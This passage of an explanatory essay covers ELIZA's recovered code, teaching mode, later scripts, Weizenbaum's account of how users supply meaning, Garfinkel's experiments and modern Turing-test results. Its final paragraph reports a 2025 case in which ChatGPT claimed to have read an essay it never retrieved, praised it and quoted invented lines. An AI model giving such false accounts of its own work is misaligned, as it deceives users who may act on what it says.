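The recovered code also lacks the keystack. It keeps only the highest-ranked keyword found so far and discards the others, so NEWKEY would have no next keyword to try. Hay counts five keywords in the published DOCTOR that use NEWKEY: DREAM, DREAMT, LIKE, REMEMBER and WAS. He thinks the changes between the printout and the paper made ELIZA steadily better at hiding its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan." NEWKEY fits that description, since it lets ELIZA try another keyword for an apt reply before falling back on PLEASE GO ON.

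ELIZA also crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today". SLIP treats the number as an address and looks in an arbitrary part of memory. Adding lists to a language like MAD carries this risk because the same 36 bits can stand for a number, six characters or the address of a list, and the program has to keep track of which. The team didn't fix the bug because that would have meant changing ELIZA's core code.

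### Teaching the program

The printout also contains a working version of the "teaching" that gave ELIZA its name. When the user types a plus sign, the conversation stops and ELIZA prints PLEASE INSTRUCT ME. The user can then display a keyword's entry, add templates or replies, replace a reply, or change a rank. Typing START resumes the conversation.

Lane and colleagues taught ELIZA the keyword HI, with a template that matched "hi" followed by anything and a reply that began with GOODBYE. When they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA replied YOUR FRIENDS, because MY had rank 2 and HI had no rank. After they entered RANK HI 9 in teaching mode, ELIZA replied to the same sentence with GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS.

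Giving HI a rank of 0 would have made ELIZA ignore it from then on, because the code accepts a ranked keyword only if its rank exceeds the highest so far, which starts at 0.

The commands support the claim in *Inventing ELIZA* that users could program ELIZA as well as talk to it. Users could see the effect of a change at once and save the new script to disk. Weizenbaum seems to have dropped these commands by the time of the 1966 paper, in which the user types EDIT to open CTSS's ordinary text editor. The recovered code has no EDIT command. But he still advised script writers to work gradually, starting with a modest set of keywords and building on it as they gained experience.

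### Later versions and other scripts

MIT Press published Berry and colleagues' *Inventing ELIZA* in July 2026. The book follows the program from 1965 to 1968 and prints the recovered code alongside scripts that had been missing for decades, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026). Berry and colleagues count at least five major versions: two from 1965, one from 1966, one from 1967, and one from 1968 or later. The last two included OPL (Open-ended Programming Language), which let several scripts be active at once and communicate with each other.

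ELIZA had other scripts besides DOCTOR. ARITHM tutored users in mathematics, SPACKS dealt with Barry Spacks's poetry about the Belsen concentration camp, and another script parodied Richard Nixon. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used YAPYAP. But Ciston (2026) writes in *The First Chatbot's Multiple Personalities*, an adaptation of the book for *IEEE Spectrum*, that people remember ELIZA as a "kindly therapist".

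The YAPYAP script survives in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, along with printouts of conversations people had with ELIZA. Shrager reports that the script exactly recreates those conversations. The printouts are better evidence of how ELIZA behaved in ordinary use than the published DOCTOR conversation, which Weizenbaum had tidied up.

The tutoring versions differed most from the program in the 1966 paper. Shrager (2024) explains in *ELIZA the original chatbot applied like a modern LLM* that the original could only react to what the user typed, whereas scripts for the extended version could make decisions by following logical rules. Paul Hayward's 1968 manual for script writers survives, and the scripting language it describes seems to include a MAD-SLIP interpreter. If so, scripts could contain their own program code, which made the line between ELIZA and its scripts less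 clear.

The source code for the OPL versions is still missing. Berry and colleagues have found only traces of it, in Project MAC's progress reports and user documentation. They suspect that CTSS backup tapes may hold later versions of ELIZA, but nobody has located any.

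## What did the 1966 paper say about how people understand programs, and do later tests support it?

ELIZA did very little processing of what people typed, yet some of them still felt understood. In the closing discussion of the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum argued that this happens because users supply most of the meaning themselves. He gave examples but no data, so most of the evidence for and against his explanation comes from other people.

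### What the user adds

Weizenbaum gave the example of a patient who tells a psychiatrist "I went for a long boat ride" and gets the reply "Tell me about boats." The patient will assume that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. That assumption may be wrong, but it lets the patient go on feeling heard, and it leads the patient to credit the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight that the reply hasn't shown.

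A therapist can hide ignorance more easily than people in most other roles. In the interview with McCorduck that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum compared ELIZA's method to cocktail party talk, where people often reply suitably to things they haven't really understood. He didn't consider this cheating, because nobody can check every remark fully. A therapist can show more ignorance than a party guest, because a patient whose psychiatrist asks about the San Francisco fishing fleet doesn't wonder how such a smart man can know nothing about it.

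Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that first-time users of DOCTOR also had to follow instructions to imagine having a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of that role. The replies quickly got worse when someone broke character. Part of the illusion was therefore make-believe that users had agreed to in advance, so a smooth conversation doesn't show how much they believed.

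Weizenbaum thought users would also explain away odd replies. A puzzling reply could even raise their opinion of the program, because they would think up a cleverer reason for it. Eventually these explanations would become too elaborate or contradict each other, and users might conclude, "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was".

Some of the best evidence that people make these repairs comes from the late 1950s, before ELIZA, when the sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited people to take part in what he called research into alternatives to psychotherapy. According to *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), participants used a microphone to ask a "counselor" yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and reflected on each answer before asking the next question. Although the answers were random, participants treated them as replies to their questions, worked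 out what the counselor "had in mind", and waited for later answers to clear up earlier ones. ELIZA's replies at least reused the user's words, so they were easier to make sense of than the counselor's. Eisenmann and colleagues add that the effort of making sense of the answers typically left people more satisfied with the conversation, but they give no figures.

Garfinkel spent 1967–68 at Harvard, where he worked on ELIZA with researchers from Massachusetts General Hospital. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that ELIZA supplied only "one half" of the exchange, like one of two violinists, and that you couldn't understand what it was doing until the other one played. Weizenbaum made much the same point with his boat ride example, but they disagreed about what to call the result. Weizenbaum later wrote of "delusional thinking", whereas Garfinkel thought that meaning always arises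 between participants, so the meaning people found in talking to ELIZA was real.

I think each is right about something different.

A user may end a session with a clearer view of a family quarrel, but would be mistaken to think ELIZA now knows about the quarrel, because the program has stored at most a rearranged phrase.

Garfinkel also tried to make conversations break down. At UCLA in 1969, he and his student William Korn used LYRIC, a teaching program that could run scripts much like ELIZA's. In one of the fifteen surviving runs, Garfinkel typed mostly hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well", followed by rows of dots. LYRIC answered one of these with "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE" and eventually printed "MACHINE DOWN". Korn wrote other scripts that gave partly random replies.

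This comes close to an experiment Weizenbaum had proposed, in which researchers would make ELIZA's replies steadily worse to find the point where users stopped believing in it. But Garfinkel and Korn did the typing themselves, and they wanted the conversation to fail. We can't tell from their runs how many bad replies an unsuspecting person would forgive, so Weizenbaum's claim about a sudden collapse has much less support than his claim about repairs.

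### Did people take ELIZA for a human?

Weizenbaum suggested two further experiments. In one, subjects would believe that a person at another typewriter was writing the replies, and the researcher would study what kind of script could sustain that belief over a long period. In the other, subjects would know they were talking to a machine, and the researcher would find out what the conversation led them to believe about it.

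Weizenbaum added that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA wasn't human. He called this a striking form of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Weizenbaum didn't report how many subjects there were, how many were hard to convince, or what they believed at the start. He asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous, so he evidently knew that his own observation wasn't enough.

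Three members of the hospital group, Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, published a paper in 1967 on the time-shared computer as a tool for studying two-person communication. Berry and Ciston reproduce part of an exchange from it. The subject reports being very depressed, and the program responds with a request to hear more about these feelings. The subject says they usually start when going to work, and it prompts for a little more detail. The program's replies would suit almost any complaint, but the exchange doesn't show whether the subject thought a person was writing them.

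McGuire and Lorch also questioned how special the therapist's role was. In a 1968 paper that Garfinkel copied into his notes, they observed that people talking as equals can nearly always evade a question, for instance by asking one in return. If so, ELIZA's evasions could seem normal in some ordinary conversations too.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a test much closer to the controlled one that Weizenbaum wanted. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges chose ELIZA over the person in 20 of 73 games in one group and 11 of 60 in the other, or 23% overall. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have chosen ELIZA about half the time. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly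 be between about 17% and 31%, and the gap between the groups could be chance.

Tests with one conversation at a time gave similar results. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had people talk for five minutes to either a human or a program and then say which it was. Participants judged ELIZA human 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. The 2024 version of the paper explains that ELIZA served as a check on the test. Failing to spot GPT-4 would have meant little if judges had also been unable to spot ELIZA.

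These results make it hard to say that ELIZA passes the Turing test. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats ELIZA's "success" as proof of the test's limits, because the test measures what people think of a machine and not whether it behaves intelligently. The conclusion is reasonable, but ELIZA's failures support it better than any success, because a test that ranks ELIZA alongside GPT-4o is a poor measure of understanding. In the 2025 experiment, judges picked GPT-4o as the human only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22% and the best version of GPT-3.5 scored 20%, while GPT-4 scored from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions.

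Some judges in the 2023 experiment chose ELIZA as the human because they thought it was too bad to be a modern AI and must be an uncooperative person. Choosing it therefore didn't necessarily mean they thought it understood them, and their reasoning was nearly the opposite of the illusion Weizenbaum described. His subjects couldn't have reasoned this way, because they had no modern chatbots to compare it with. They had also agreed to play along, whereas Turing-test judges are trying to identify the machine. So although the 23% figure is good evidence of how ELIZA does under suspicious questioning today, it is weak evidence of how people saw it in 1966.

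Five minutes is also much shorter than the "long period of time" Weizenbaum had in mind. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a replication that gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes, to test whether longer conversations would help them spot newer systems such as GPT-5.

### Does explaining the program dispel the illusion?

Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper by claiming that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains it plainly enough, and he wanted his explanation of ELIZA to have that effect on readers.

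The subjects who were "very hard to convince" are a slight problem for this claim, since presumably someone had told them that ELIZA was a machine, though perhaps not how it worked.

The best-known evidence is the story of Weizenbaum's secretary. People often cite it from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but he had already told it in the 1967 paper. In that version, the secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and said "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" The 1976 version is much the same, but Weizenbaum used it to show how quickly people became emotionally involved with a computer, whereas in 1967 he had used it to show how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

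Both versions come from Weizenbaum, and neither includes the secretary's own account. Berry and Ciston point out that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the published conversation, although Weizenbaum never said they were the same person. At first they thought either woman might be a composite or even a joke. In an August 2024 update, they wrote that they now believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty". So she probably existed, but that doesn't establish what she meant.

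Her request is weak evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her, because anyone typing about a personal matter might want their boss to leave the room. Eisenmann and colleagues report the sociologist Michael Lynch's suggestion that privacy may have been part of ELIZA's appeal. If so, she could have enjoyed confiding in the program because no person was listening.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* presents a more direct challenge. Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues to chat with ELIZA while he looked on, and many confessed problems in their lives and relationships. They still felt this intimacy after he explained how the program worked and that it understood nothing. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that Weizenbaum's opening claim covers only part of the illusion. Explaining a program may change whether people call it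 intelligent without changing how it feels to talk to it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by letting people talk to DOCTOR, explaining the rules to half of them, and comparing how the two groups behave in a second session.

People usually call this phenomenon the "ELIZA effect". Writers generally cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 defined it as people's tendency "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together. He didn't claim to have discovered it, and wrote that "mountains of prose" already existed on the subject, including Weizenbaum's 1976 book. Others use the term more loosely, such as Smithsonian magazine, which applies it to projecting human qualities onto a machine. The secretary may fit that description, but she less clearly fits Hofstadter's, because she could have wanted privacy without overestimating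 the program.

### What would count as understanding?

Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of a program's understanding was whether it could "draw valid conclusions" from what it was told, not whether it could keep a conversation going. If a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a better ELIZA should tentatively infer that he is divorced or a widower, while allowing that he might be confused. The 1966 program couldn't do this because it threw away nearly everything the user typed. More storage alone wouldn't have been enough, since the program would also have had to select what to keep.

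Weizenbaum thought a useful successor to ELIZA must also reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them. He wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. For example, its reply PLEASE GO ON keeps the user typing but gives them no reason to supply the information the program is missing.

The 1967 paper includes a conversation in which a later version of ELIZA calculates areas from rules the user types in. The rules include that the area of a sphere is pi times its diameter squared, and that the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user gives the radius of a ball as 10 and asks for its area. The program has no information about what a ball is, so it asks whether to assume that the ball is a circle. The user says no. The program then suggests that the ball is a sphere and an object, and the user agrees. The rules give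 a diameter of 20 and an area of pi × 20², and the program prints 1256.6359. Later the user states that a globe is a sphere and that a sphere is an object, and the program finds the globe's area without asking anything.

The other main improvement was keeping track of context. In another example from the 1967 paper, the program treats "maybe" as a no when the user is giving reasons and as a yes when the user is discussing headaches. The program behind the "Men are all alike" conversation could not do this. Each of its replies responded only to the line before, except the last, which came from MEMORY, and Weizenbaum told readers that any continuity they saw was an illusion.

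He also made the standard for understanding less absolute. He argued that to understand someone completely, you would have to share their entire life experience, which no human does. People understand each other "to within acceptable tolerances", and what is acceptable depends on the purpose. By this standard a machine can understand some things, and he concluded that the programs in his 1967 examples "understood what they were being told", which is surprising given that he became famous as a critic of AI. His reason was that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and finally answers ours. Correct answers are much stronger evidence of understanding than relevant questions, which DOCTOR could seem to ask, and the geometry program answered correctly within one narrow subject.

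Weizenbaum also worried about credibility outside conversation. He wrote that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible had to judge whether to believe it, much like someone talking to ELIZA. The program showed how easily a computer could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he saw "a certain danger" in that.

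The "perhaps" is important, because DOCTOR hardly asserted anything a user could act on. The Turing tests don't fill this gap either, since the judges only had to identify the human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, Bergen warns that people could use bots to persuade others to share their social security numbers or vote for a party. That danger is greatest when the victim mistakes the bot for a person, whereas the danger Weizenbaum described remains even when everyone knows the output comes from a computer.

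Current language models draw valid conclusions from what people tell them, so they pass the test of understanding that ELIZA failed, but Weizenbaum's points about concealment and credibility still apply to them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised an essay it hadn't retrieved, told her it had read "every word", and quoted lines that weren't hers. Like ELIZA's PLEASE GO ON, these replies hid a failure and kept the conversation going, but they also gave her false information she might have acted on. She caught the invented quotations because she had written the essays.
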